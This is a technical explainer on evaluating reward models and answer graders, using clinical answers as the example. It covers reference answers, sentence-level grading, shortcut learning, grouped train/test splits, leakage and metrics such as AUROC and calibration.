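Giving a reward model a reference answer makes grading much easier. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), a generative reward model with 27 billion parameters exceeded 90% accuracy on questions with checkable answers when given one.

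Training makes small models much better at the comparison. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Llama-3.2-3B, a small general model working from instructions, got 61% right. xVerify-3B, a model of about the same size trained for this task, got 90%. The best large model working from instructions got 96%.

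Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. The best trained grader and the best prompted judge both scored 87.9% on this set. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, barely more than the 70.9% a grader would get by marking every answer incorrect. They left out open-ended questions, so these results apply to numbers, expressions, multiple-choice letters and short phrases rather than to paragraphs of clinical advice.

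Even short answers can be hard to compare. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) points out that whether 1 + 3.14 matches 1 + π depends on the question and the marking criterion. Likewise, "between 7 and 8 g/dL" may or may not match a reference answer of 7.

Another approach replaces the grader with the probability that the generator assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that, on general questions, one such method scored a randomly chosen response that humans had labelled correct above a randomly chosen one labelled incorrect about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based grader and 61% for fixed rules. These methods still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

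As with rubrics, the drawback is that an expert has to work on each new question before anyone can score an answer to it. A mistake in the reference also affects the scoring of every answer to that question. For example, if the reference gives an outdated threshold, the grader will reject every up-to-date answer.

### Training on whole answers or on sentences

A single grade for a whole answer doesn't identify which sentence was wrong. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sentence-level grades train a better reward model. The dataset contained 2,133 queries from Tencent's search engine and 8,648 Chinese answers, with 93,322 sentences in total. One annotator marked whether each sentence was faithful, meaning that it agreed with the retrieved documents. Another then used web searches and reference works to check whether it was true, and wrote a short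 reason.

The two marks can differ. In one example, a retrieved document claimed that e-commerce law requires sellers who fail to deliver to pay three to ten times the price. The answer repeated this, so it was faithful to the document, but the law sets no such ratio.

The "thinking-supervised" reward model produces a faithfulness mark, a reason and a correctness mark for each sentence. It first learned to reproduce the annotators' marks and reasons token by token. It then went through reinforcement learning, where it earned a reward for getting the correctness mark right, half as much for the faithfulness mark, and a bonus for catching incorrect sentences. The bonus mattered because about 87% of sentences were correct. Without it, reinforcement learning made the model worse at identifying the incorrect ones.

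Ma and colleagues compared this model with two baselines built from the same 32-billion-parameter language model. One learned a single correctness score for each answer, and the other learned only the correctness mark of each sentence. The test set had 214 queries with about four answers each.

| Training material | F1 on incorrect sentences | Worst answer identified |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer scores | 0.256 | 32.2% |
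| Sentence correctness | 0.319 | 34.8% |
| Sentence correctness and faithfulness | 0.324 | 34.8% |
| The same, with written reasons | 0.338 | 36.4% |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning | 0.345 | 36.9% |

The F1 column is unfair to the whole-answer model, which has to give every sentence in an answer the same score. Even labelling every sentence incorrect would give an F1 of about 0.22. The last column is a better comparison because it shows how often each model picked out the answer with the largest share of incorrect sentences. By that measure, sentence grades added 2.6 percentage points and written reasons added another 1.6.

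With 214 queries, each percentage has a standard error of about three points, so the order of the methods is plausible, but the difference between any one method and the next is not well established. The figures may also be too high, because Ma and colleagues kept the version of each model with the best detection rate and list only a training set and a test set. If they chose the versions using the test set, some of the measured performance is luck. Even the best model failed to identify the worst answer for almost two-thirds of the queries.

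The evidence for detailed grades is stronger in mathematics. In an experiment cited by Liu and colleagues, reward models chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. One trained on grades for individual steps chose a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on grades for whole solutions. However, *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates whole-answer labels as much cheaper and easier to use in new domains, since they don't depend on how a subject divides into steps. Because grades for individual sentences miss omissions, a clinical reward model could have one head trained on the accuracy of each sentence and another on the completeness of the whole answer.

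### Rewording, translation and new subjects

A reward model doesn't strictly need a head or a verdict. An implicit reward model is an ordinary language model whose score for an answer is

*r* = β ln[π(answer) / π<sub>ref</sub>(answer)]

where π is the probability of writing the answer after training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. An answer scores highly if training has made the model more likely to write it. Direct preference optimisation, a common way to train language models on preferences, produces such a scorer as a by-product. A model with a linear head is called explicit.

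Razin and colleagues trained both types on the same 2,000 preference pairs from a collection of general chat answers, using the Bradley-Terry loss and six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then measured how often each type scored the preferred answer higher, where guessing would give 50%. For some tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased or translated both answers and left the prompt unchanged.

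| Test material | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New chat answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench) | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| Code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models did better on every version of the chat answers, while the implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. In a second experiment, both types were trained on RewardMATH and reached 97% on new examples from that collection. On RewardBench's mathematics, however, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Both types scored near or below chance on chat answers, so excellent results in mathematics did not predict good results on chat.

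The proposed cause is that implicit models depend more on the exact tokens in an answer. In an explicit model, a training step affects another answer mainly through the similarity of their hidden representations, which largely reflect meaning. In an implicit model, the effect also depends on whether the answers share tokens. Training an implicit model to favour "transfuse below 7 g/dL" makes those tokens more probable, which can lower the probability of a paraphrase such as "hold blood until haemoglobin drops under seven".

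Razin and colleagues proved that, in the extreme case where answers are one token long and the backbone is fixed, an implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 50% on answers whose tokens were absent from training. They also trained both kinds of model to prefer phrases of agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", over phrases of disagreement. On new phrases with similar meanings, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time.

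Implicit models can learn to recognise correct answers without being able to write them. In a test on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network once, they told valid cycles from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce a single valid one. This is evidence against the explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them.

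These experiments used preferences rather than expert grades of correctness, and nobody has explained why the implicit models did better on mathematics and code. Still, a clinical grader will constantly have to score familiar advice in new words, which favours an explicit head. An explicit head gives only partial protection against rewording, since paraphrasing alone reduced the explicit models' margin over guessing by about a quarter.

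The same experiments tested the "Yes" or "No" grader without a written assessment. It averaged 66.6% accuracy on paraphrased and translated answers, against 66.5% for the linear head, and 61.6% on mathematics and code, against 62.1%. Any general advantage of generative graders on new material therefore probably comes from the written reasoning rather than from giving the verdict as a word.

### Shortcuts

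Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that predicts the grade in the training data but has little to do with the intended task. *DynaCF* (2026) lists response length, formatting, verbosity, expressions of confidence and template-like phrases as common shortcuts in reward models.

A reward model can learn shortcuts, such as judging answers by their length, because the loss doesn't depend on why a prediction is right. Suppose half of the training answers are long, and 80% of the long ones and 30% of the short ones are correct. A model that approves every long answer and rejects every short one is right 75% of the time. If the answers later come from a generator that always writes long ones, the same model approves all of them, including the incorrect ones.

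Stock phrases can work the same way. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, for surface features that predict which answers are preferred. A teacherly opening phrase was predictive in the mathematics section, and formatted headings were predictive in the section on factual accuracy. A reward model could use these patterns without knowing any mathematics or facts.

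Developers can look for a shortcut by changing one feature of an answer and holding the rest constant. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compared a reward model's scores for a rewritten answer and a shortened version with the same content. If the longer version consistently scores higher, the model is rewarding length. For clinical answers, developers can run the opposite test by changing "7 g/dL" to "9 g/dL", and nothing else, and checking that the score falls.

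Pairs like these can also go into the training set, so that length and style no longer predict the grade there. Liu and colleagues describe one method that trains on pairs differing only in real quality. This works for shortcuts that somebody has thought of, and *DynaCF* criticises many existing remedies for relying on a fixed list of shortcuts. Removing the influence of length entirely would also be a mistake, because complete answers are usually longer.

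### When to stop, and where to draw the line

An epoch is one pass through the training set. With each epoch the model fits the training grades more closely, and eventually it starts to memorise individual answers. The validation set shows when this happens, as in these invented figures.

| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
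| 4 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

Developers would keep the version saved after the third epoch. Validation accuracy may barely change between the third and fifth epochs even if the loss rises, because the loss can rise just from the model becoming more confident in its existing mistakes. Loss is therefore a better criterion than accuracy for choosing a version whose scores will be used as probabilities.

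The validation set also helps to set the decision threshold, the score above which the system treats an answer as correct. Let *C*<sub>accept</sub> be the cost of accepting an incorrect answer and *C*<sub>reject</sub> the cost of rejecting a correct one. Accepting an answer with score *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*<sub>accept</sub>, and rejecting it costs *pC*<sub>reject</sub>. Accepting is cheaper when

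*p* > *C*<sub>accept</sub> / (*C*<sub>accept</sub> + *C*<sub>reject</sub>)

If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as discarding a sound one, the cutoff for accepting an answer is a predicted probability of 0.5 that it is sound. If accepting a dangerous transfusion threshold is nine times as bad as discarding a sound answer, the cutoff is 0.9.

This formula assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities. If they aren't, developers can try many thresholds on the validation set and keep the one with the lowest total cost or the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on correct answers and the accuracy on incorrect ones. Plain accuracy is a poor guide because when 92% of answers are correct, approving every answer is 92% accurate but has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. The choice of threshold is also imprecise, because 500 validation answers at that base rate include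 only 40 incorrect ones, so each changes the accuracy on incorrect answers by 2.5 points.

A validation set exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that set. If the validation answers come from the same questions and generators as the training answers, length will predict correctness about as well in both sets, and a model that grades by length will appear to have learned medicine.

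## Dividing the data into training, validation and test sets

Whether a test can expose such shortcuts depends on how researchers divide the graded answers.

### Four kinds of unseen material

Test material can be "unseen" in four ways. The examples below assume a reward model trained on graded answers about upper gastrointestinal bleeding, including answers to the haemoglobin question.

| What is new | Example |
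|---|---|
| Answer | Another answer to the haemoglobin question, from a generator that also wrote training answers |
| Question | An answer about when to restart a blood thinner, if no training answer dealt with that |
| Generator | An answer to the haemoglobin question from a language model that wrote none of the training answers |
| Domain | An answer about asthma |

The right test depends on how the grader will be used. An exam board with thousands of answers to the same question needs a grader that works on new answers to that question, and it can have people grade a few hundred of them first. A medical assistant gets new questions every day, and its operator will replace the language model from time to time, so its grader has to work when both the question and the model are new.

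### SemEval-2013 Task 7

Researchers were separating these cases long before language models wrote the answers. *SemEval-2013 Task 7* (Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues, 2013) describes a competition in which nine teams built programs to grade students' short answers to science questions. The organisers made separate test sets for new answers, new questions and new domains. They had no test set for new generators because students wrote the answers.

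Each item consisted of a question, a reference answer and a student's answer of one or two sentences. The larger of two collections, SciEntsBank, had about 10,000 answers to 197 questions in 15 areas of science. The labels were "correct", "partially correct", "contradictory", "irrelevant" and "non-domain" (for replies such as "I don't know"). In the simplest version of the task, every label except "correct" counted as incorrect. One organiser checked every SciEntsBank test label by hand, but the team did not have the resources to check all the training labels.

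The SciEntsBank training set had 4,969 answers. For the new-answer test, the organisers set aside 540 randomly chosen answers to the training questions. For the new-question test, they withheld all 733 answers to a random selection of questions. The new-domain test consisted of all 4,562 answers from three areas of science. The table gives the macro-F1 for correct and incorrect answers.

| System | New answers | New questions | New domains |
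|---|---|---|---|
| CoMeT | 0.768 | 0.579 | 0.670 |
| ETS, second system | 0.762 | 0.602 | 0.543 |
| SoftCardinality | 0.715 | 0.737 | 0.705 |
| Word-overlap baseline | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.650 |

CoMeT was the best of nine systems on new answers but the second worst on new questions, where it did worse than a simple baseline based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer. The system with the best score on new answers would therefore have been a poor choice for new questions. Harder questions probably don't explain the drop, because the baseline scored slightly higher on the new questions than on the old ones. SoftCardinality, whose developers emphasised measures of similarity between texts, did much better than CoMeT on the new questions.

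The other collection, Beetle, covered only electricity and electronics. Its best score fell from 0.833 on new answers to 0.720 on new questions, where no system beat the baseline's 0.725. The drop on new questions was also larger when the grading was finer. With all five labels, the best SciEntsBank score (an F1 weighted by how common each label is) fell from 0.625 on new answers to 0.492 on new questions and 0.471 on new domains.

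Current graders handle these test sets better. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a grader built on an eight-billion-parameter language model, using the labels "correct", "partially correct" and "incorrect". The four versions averaged 0.725 on SciEntsBank's new questions and 0.720 on its new domains. These scores can't be compared directly with the 2013 results, which used different labels, but graders now do almost as well on this collection's new domains as on its new questions. These graders get a reference answer and a description of each score level for every question, which probably helps.

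### Why a random split by answer is the weakest test

The simplest way to divide the data is to assign each graded answer to a set at random. Nearly every question then has answers in both the training and the test set, and those answers are similar. Wang and Ormerod (2024), in *Generative Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation for Automated Short Answer Scoring*, point out that if every correct answer paraphrases the reference answer, the correct answers also paraphrase one another. Their grader uses this similarity by looking up similar graded answers and showing them to a language model as examples. For a new question, it can only look up answers to other questions.

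Incorrect answers also repeat, because generators tend to make the same mistakes. If "below 9 g/dL" appears in thirty wrong answers to the haemoglobin question, a reward model trained on twenty-four of them can reject the other six without having learned anything else about transfusion.

A reward model can even do well without using the content of the answers. Suppose generators get ten questions right 90% of the time and another ten right 20% of the time. A model that learns which questions are easy can approve every answer to those and reject every answer to the hard ones. It will be 85% accurate on a random split of the answers. On new questions with the same mix of difficulty, if it can't predict which are hard, it would be 55% accurate by approving every answer.

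Comparing answers to the same question removes this advantage. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state) to predict from the start of the model's reasoning whether its answer would be right. Across 73 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time.

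Leakage occurs when information about the test material gets into training. Its most direct form is near-identical answers, which are common at low temperatures. If each answer has a 20% chance of going into the test set, the probability that a test answer with *k* near-copies has at least one of them in the training set is 1 − 0.2<sup>*k*</sup>, or 80% for one copy and 96% for two. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that a classifier got almost perfect scores even on control data that contained nothing to learn, because identical items were on both sides of the split. Keeping duplicates on the same side removed the leak.

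Leakage sometimes matters less than this. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a detector of false answers on a collection with several questions about each scientist. The detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance), was 0.917 when questions about the same person could fall on both sides of the split and 0.908 when they could not. Part of this small gap may come from another difference between the two test procedures. The size of the effect is hard to know without running both splits.

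### An example with twenty questions

Suppose five generators each write ten answers to each of 20 questions, giving 50 answers per question and 1,000 in total. The table shows four ways to divide them.

| Split | Training set | Test set | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| By answer | 800 random answers | The other 200 | The model can grade more answers by these five generators to these 20 questions |
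| By question | 800 answers to 16 questions | 200 answers to 4 questions | It can grade these generators' answers to similar new questions |
| By generator | 800 answers by 4 generators | 200 answers by 1 generator | It can grade a new generator's answers to these 20 questions |
| By both | 640 answers by 4 generators to 16 questions | 40 answers by 1 generator to 4 questions | It can grade a new generator's answers to similar new questions |

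Splitting by both question and generator leaves 320 answers in neither set. Half are the withheld generator's answers to training questions, and half are the training generators' answers to withheld questions. Each half can serve as a further test of the same trained model. If researchers also hold back a random tenth of the 640 training answers, they can measure all four conditions at once. A model that scores 90% on new answers, 88% with a new generator and 70% on new questions needs more training questions, and more generators would help it little.

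The claims in the last column are still weakly supported, because four questions and one generator are small samples, however many answers they supply. If all 20 questions are about bleeding, none of these splits tests how well the reward model grades answers about asthma. Giuffrè and colleagues split the answers in their bleeding study by generator.

### Making a grouped split

A grouped split keeps related answers in the same set. Each group contains all the answers to one question and to rewordings of it. For example, answers to "When should I give this patient blood?" and "What is the transfusion threshold in upper gastrointestinal bleeding?" belong in the same set. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a test of AI tutors, sorts variants of an exercise into families that share a core idea and never divides a family between sets.

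If question A uses the same guideline passage as question B, and question C is a rewording of B, all three should stay in the same set, even if A and C have no direct link. *TCE at Qur'an QA 2023 Shared Task* (2024) handled repeated questions and passages with a disjoint-set algorithm, which starts with every item in its own group and merges two groups whenever it finds a link between them.

Researchers can check the split by finding the most similar training item for each test item. *Refnd* (2026) did this for peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. After a random split, many test peptides had a nearly identical neighbour in the training set, while a split designed around similarity left very few with a neighbour above the chosen similarity limit of 50%. For text, researchers could compare hidden representations and read the closest pairs. If two questions have interchangeable answers,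 researchers should merge the groups that contain them.

Generators also need grouping, because the same language model at two temperatures counts as two generators but writes in much the same style at both. A test of new generators is therefore stricter if it holds out a model at every setting, and preferably closely related models too.

Each question's set should be fixed before training starts and should not change when more data is added. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning questions with a stable hash, a fixed formula that turns each question's identifier into a number, which determines its set. With a random shuffle, adding questions can move old ones from the test set to the training set unnoticed, even if the shuffle uses the same seed.

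The validation set, like the test set, should contain only questions that don't appear in training. Otherwise developers will choose the version that performs best on the training questions and find out only in the final test that it handles new ones badly. With 20 questions, 12 could go to training, four to validation and four to the test. Nobody should use the test answers to revise the grading instructions, set the decision threshold or decide which answers to exclude.

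A suspiciously high score can reveal a leak that grouping missed. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* describes one collection in which a caption classifier's AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.730 once the researchers had given both classes the same presentation. In another collection, a score of 0.90 based on where the texts came from fell to 0.500, which is chance. Clinical data would have this problem if physicians wrote most of the correct answers and a language model that often uses bullet points wrote most of the incorrect ones. Grouping by question would not help, because the formatting would also predict the grade on new questions.

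### Using the test set once

Choosing between versions by their test-set scores inflates the score of the version chosen. Suppose developers compare several versions on 200 independent answers, and every version has a true accuracy of 85%. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 points, so the highest score will usually exceed 85% by luck. The table shows the average excess over 85% when the versions' measured accuracies are independent and when they have a correlation of 0.75.

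| Versions compared | Excess if independent | Excess if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 2.4 points |
| 100 | 6.3 points | 3.2 points |

Versions of one model usually make many of the same mistakes, so the last column is more realistic. (A correlation of *r* multiplies the excess by √(1 − *r*).) Every change made after looking at the test score, including a new threshold or a new rule for excluding answers, counts as another version. The excess is also larger when the test answers come from only a few questions, because the standard error is larger.

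The four graders in *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* scored 0.702, 0.751, 0.747 and 0.701 on SciEntsBank's new questions. Reporting only the best score would give a figure 2.6 points above their average, and the test set can't show how much of that gap is luck.

If developers change a model after it fails its test, they need new test questions to check whether it has improved. They can still use the old test set as validation data.

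### Nested validation for small collections

With only 20 questions, withholding eight for validation and testing leaves only 12 for training. Leave-one-question-out validation uses every question for both training and testing. Researchers train a model on 19 questions, use it to score the answers to the remaining one, and repeat this until they have left out each question once. Each answer then has a score from a model trained only on other questions.

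The developers still have to choose settings, such as the number of epochs. If they pick the settings with the best leave-one-out results and then report those same results, they have again chosen on the test set. Nested validation avoids this by making the choice separately within each round:

1. Set one question aside.
2. Divide the other 19 questions into five groups. For each candidate setting, train on four groups and score the fifth, until each group has been scored.
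3. Retrain on all 19 questions with the best setting.
4. Score the answers to the question set aside.

With four candidate settings, each round takes 21 training runs, so all 20 rounds take 420. That is quick for a linear head on a fixed backbone but slow if training also adjusts the backbone. Kirin needed fewer runs because it kept one fixed group of test questions and used cross-validation by question on the rest to choose the settings.

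The result describes the whole training procedure rather than any single model, because different rounds may choose different settings. Developers normally train the final model by applying the same procedure to all 20 questions. They can also leave out a question and a generator together. In the example above, this takes 100 rounds, each with 760 training answers and ten test answers. Nested validation makes good use of 20 questions and five generators, but it doesn't make them more varied.

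### Two meanings of "validation"

Medical researchers use "validation" to mean testing a finished model, not choosing between versions. Internal validation uses patients from the same source as the training data, often through a random split or cross-validation. External validation uses patients from a different source, such as another hospital or a later period.

The word "development" causes the same confusion. Medical researchers use development data to fit a model, while in machine learning a "dev set" is another name for a validation set. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* uses the word in the machine-learning sense. For each subject, its development set has 18 families of exercises for adjusting the rubric, and 42 families are used for the reported results.

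The term "external validation" is ambiguous for a reward model because test data can be new in different ways. Answers from another hospital's chatbot, for example, could address the same questions as the training answers, or different questions in the same style. Readers therefore have to check which questions, generators and domains the researchers withheld from training.

### How much accuracy falls

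LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the effects of unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar answers separately. Their reward model had learned people's preferences between summaries, so each prompt was a text to summarise and each answer was a summary. They measured how often the model gave the preferred summary the higher score. To create a distribution shift, they machine-translated the English prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages. The last column gives the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

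| Prompt | Summaries | Accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 9% of its margin over guessing when the prompts were translated and 30% when the summaries were translated. (The 65.7% comes from translation in the original, though Liu and colleagues attribute it to replacing random words.) The result for summaries agrees with the experiment by Razin and colleagues described above, in which models with a linear head lost 9 to 11 points when the answers were in French or Spanish.

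In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words in the prompts at random, and even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected. The model's scores seem to have depended largely on the summaries alone, which may explain why translating the prompts also reduced accuracy so little. Relying so little on the prompt would be a serious fault in a clinical grader, because "7 g/dL" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. A translated prompt also has the same content as the original, so these figures don't show how accurate the model is when the question itself is new.

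Altering words in the summaries at first reduced the model's accuracy faster than its confidence, which made it overconfident. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the summaries were close to nonsense. Mildly unfamiliar answers may therefore pose a greater risk than bizarre ones.

LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar material from the scores alone, using −ln(e<sup>*r*<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>*r*<sub>2</sub></sup>), which is high when the scores of the two summaries, *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, are both low. It separated translated summaries from English ones with an AUROC of 0.73, and translated prompts from English ones with an AUROC of 0.63. For a single answer the formula reduces to −*r*, so it can't distinguish an unfamiliar answer from a bad one.

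Sun, Gombert and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on new questions in *ALICE*, a collection of 16,572 student answers in German. They randomly withheld 22 of its 112 questions from training. Their best grader of overall performance had a macro-F1 of 0.767 on new answers to training questions and 0.695 on new questions. Some of this drop may come from the mix of subjects, because mathematics made up 16% of the answers to new questions but 6% of the other test answers.

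The drop in performance was larger when the same language model had to judge whether students used particular scientific concepts, a task that excluded mathematics. A grader that compared each answer with a description of every score level fell from 0.710 on familiar questions to 0.578 on new ones. A grader that chose from a fixed list of labels, with the descriptions only included in its input, fell from 0.720 to 0.527. The two designs performed about equally well on familiar questions, so the first one's advantage was visible only on new questions.

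*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) tests generalisation to new generators, using a model trained to predict whether an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks in several steps) will succeed. On new tasks in customer service, software functions and simulated clinical work, the predictor's AUROC averaged about 0.86 when its training data included the agent's own language model, 0.795 after training on one other language model, and 0.835 after training on two others. The extra model brought no new tasks, so the improvement from 0.795 to 0.835 came from the variety of generators. These figures may be optimistic for a clinical grader, because the predictor saw four successful and four failed attempts at each new task before making its predictions.

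Performance drops most on new domains, and the size of the drop depends on how far the domain is from the training material. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model trained on mathematics that worked fairly well in physics and chemistry but much worse in psychology and history. In *Rubric Spans are Label Representations*, graders trained on a second English collection of student answers scored about 0.89 on it, while the best grader trained on other collections scored 0.71. On a Portuguese collection with a four-level scale, the corresponding scores were 0.67 and 0.48. When Gill and colleagues tested their predictor on a type of task absent from its training, it did no better than an untrained version.

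## Measuring how well the predictions carry over

How much a reward model's performance drops on new material depends partly on the measure. The same scores can look excellent on one measure and useless on another, so researchers have to choose a measure that fits how people will use the scores.

### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Once developers set a decision threshold, every test answer falls into one of four groups. A correct answer is a true positive (TP) if the model accepts it and a false negative (FN) if the model rejects it. An incorrect answer is a true negative (TN) if the model rejects it and a false positive (FP) if the model accepts it. The last column of the table is for a rule that accepts every answer in a test where 90 of 100 are correct.

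| Measure | Formula | Always "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 90% |
| Accuracy on correct answers (sensitivity) | TP / (TP + FN) | 100% |
| Accuracy on incorrect answers (specificity) | TN / (TN + FP) | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 50% |

A model that accepts 84 of the 90 correct answers and catches 5 of the 10 incorrect ones is more useful than this rule, yet its accuracy is 89% and its balanced accuracy is 72%. Plain accuracy still gives the share of verdicts that will be right on material with the same base rate, which is what matters if both kinds of error are equally serious.

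*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two automated judges that checked 1,000 responses for rule violations, which 83 of the responses contained. The first judge missed 20 violations and the second missed 36, but the second raised fewer false alarms. The second judge therefore had higher accuracy (90% against 85%), even though the first had higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

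Their case for balanced accuracy rests on ranking systems. If a share *x* of a generator's answers is correct, the grader accepts a share

*y* = sensitivity × *x* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *x*)

The measured gap between two generators equals the true gap multiplied by the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is twice its balanced accuracy minus 1. With a balanced accuracy of 81%, a true gap of ten points appears as about six. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge for ranking 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. The argument assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every generator, but Collot and colleagues note that language models can favour answers from related models.

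The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the base rate of correct answers, which balanced accuracy doesn't reflect. Suppose a reward model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and so a balanced accuracy of 85%. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 810 correct and 20 incorrect ones, so 2.4% of the accepted answers are wrong. If only 500 are correct, it accepts 450 correct and 100 incorrect ones, so 18% are wrong. A hospital that shows patients only the accepted answers needs to know the error rate among those answers as well as the balanced accuracy.

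### Ranking and calibration

The ROC curve avoids the choice of a threshold. It plots sensitivity against the share of incorrect answers accepted, for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUROC, equals

*P*(*S*<sub>+</sub> > *S*<sub>−</sub>) + ½*P*(*S*<sub>+</sub> = *S*<sub>−</sub>)

where *S*<sub>+</sub> and *S*<sub>−</sub> are the scores of a randomly chosen correct and incorrect answer. The base rate does not affect it. Neither does any change to the scores that preserves their order, so a model can have a perfect AUROC while giving every answer between 0.97 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.5 would then accept everything. If scores drift upwards on a new generator's answers, the AUROC may hold steady while the old threshold stops working.

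Calibration is the agreement between scores and actual frequencies. Researchers usually sort the answers into bins by score and calculate the expected calibration error:

Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub>/*n*) × |average score in bin *b* − share of bin *b* that experts approved|

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in the bin and *n* the total. If 200 answers average a score of 0.95 and experts approved 160 of them, that bin is off by 15 points. Calibration matters when developers derive a threshold from the costs of errors. But a model that gives every answer 0.9, in a set where 90% are correct, has a calibration error of zero and can't tell any two answers apart.

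Rank correlation suits grades in points, and comparisons of how experts and a reward model order several generators. Spearman's coefficient, with no ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the difference between an item's two ranks and *n* is now the number of items. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the number of pairs. Both run from −1 to 1. If experts award 2, 5, 8 and 11 points and the model predicts 5, 8, 11 and 14, both coefficients are 1 although every prediction is three points too high. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) therefore reports Spearman's coefficient next to the typical size of the errors, and found a trade-off between the two. A perfect ranking of a few generators is also weak evidence, because a random order of four is right one time in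 24.

### Knowing the question or judging the answer

Like accuracy on a random split, the other measures can reward a model for just knowing which questions are easy. Suppose that questions A and B have ten answers each, and that nine of A's answers and one of B's are correct. A model gives every answer to A a score of 0.9 and every answer to B a score of 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it is right about nine answers to each question, so its accuracy is 90%. So is its balanced accuracy. Its calibration error is zero. The AUROC compares each of the ten correct answers with each of the ten incorrect ones:

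| Pair | Number | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to A, incorrect answer to B | 81 | 81 |
| Both answers to the same question (always tied) | 18 | 9 |
| Correct answer to B, incorrect answer to A | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is thus 0.90, but within each question it is 0.50. A system that uses this model to choose one of the ten answers to each question has to break a ten-way tie at random. It will be right 90% of the time on A and 10% on B, the same as without the model, while a perfect selector would always be right.

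Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

AUROC<sub>pooled</sub> = λ × AUROC<sub>within</sub> + (1 − λ) × AUROC<sub>between</sub>

where λ is the share of the pairs that come from the same question. It is 0.18 in the example and shrinks quickly as questions are added. In the collections of AI agents' task attempts that Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, fewer than 0.07% of the pairs came from the same agent and task. A rule that knew only how often each task failed reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, with exactly 0.500 within tasks.

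Published scores can fall a lot under this test. Bulut reconstructed a probe that predicts whether a language model's answer will be right from the first four tokens of its reasoning. The probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its average within each of the 22 mathematics problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare was 0.496. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller drop, from 0.855 to 0.735, for a prompted judge on factual questions. That judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, though less well than the pooled figure suggested.

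The same pattern appears when the score is a language model's own certainty, meaning how strongly it favoured the tokens it chose. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four measures of certainty on five models. On every model, each measure was better at identifying the questions the model tended to get right than at picking out the right answers to a given question.

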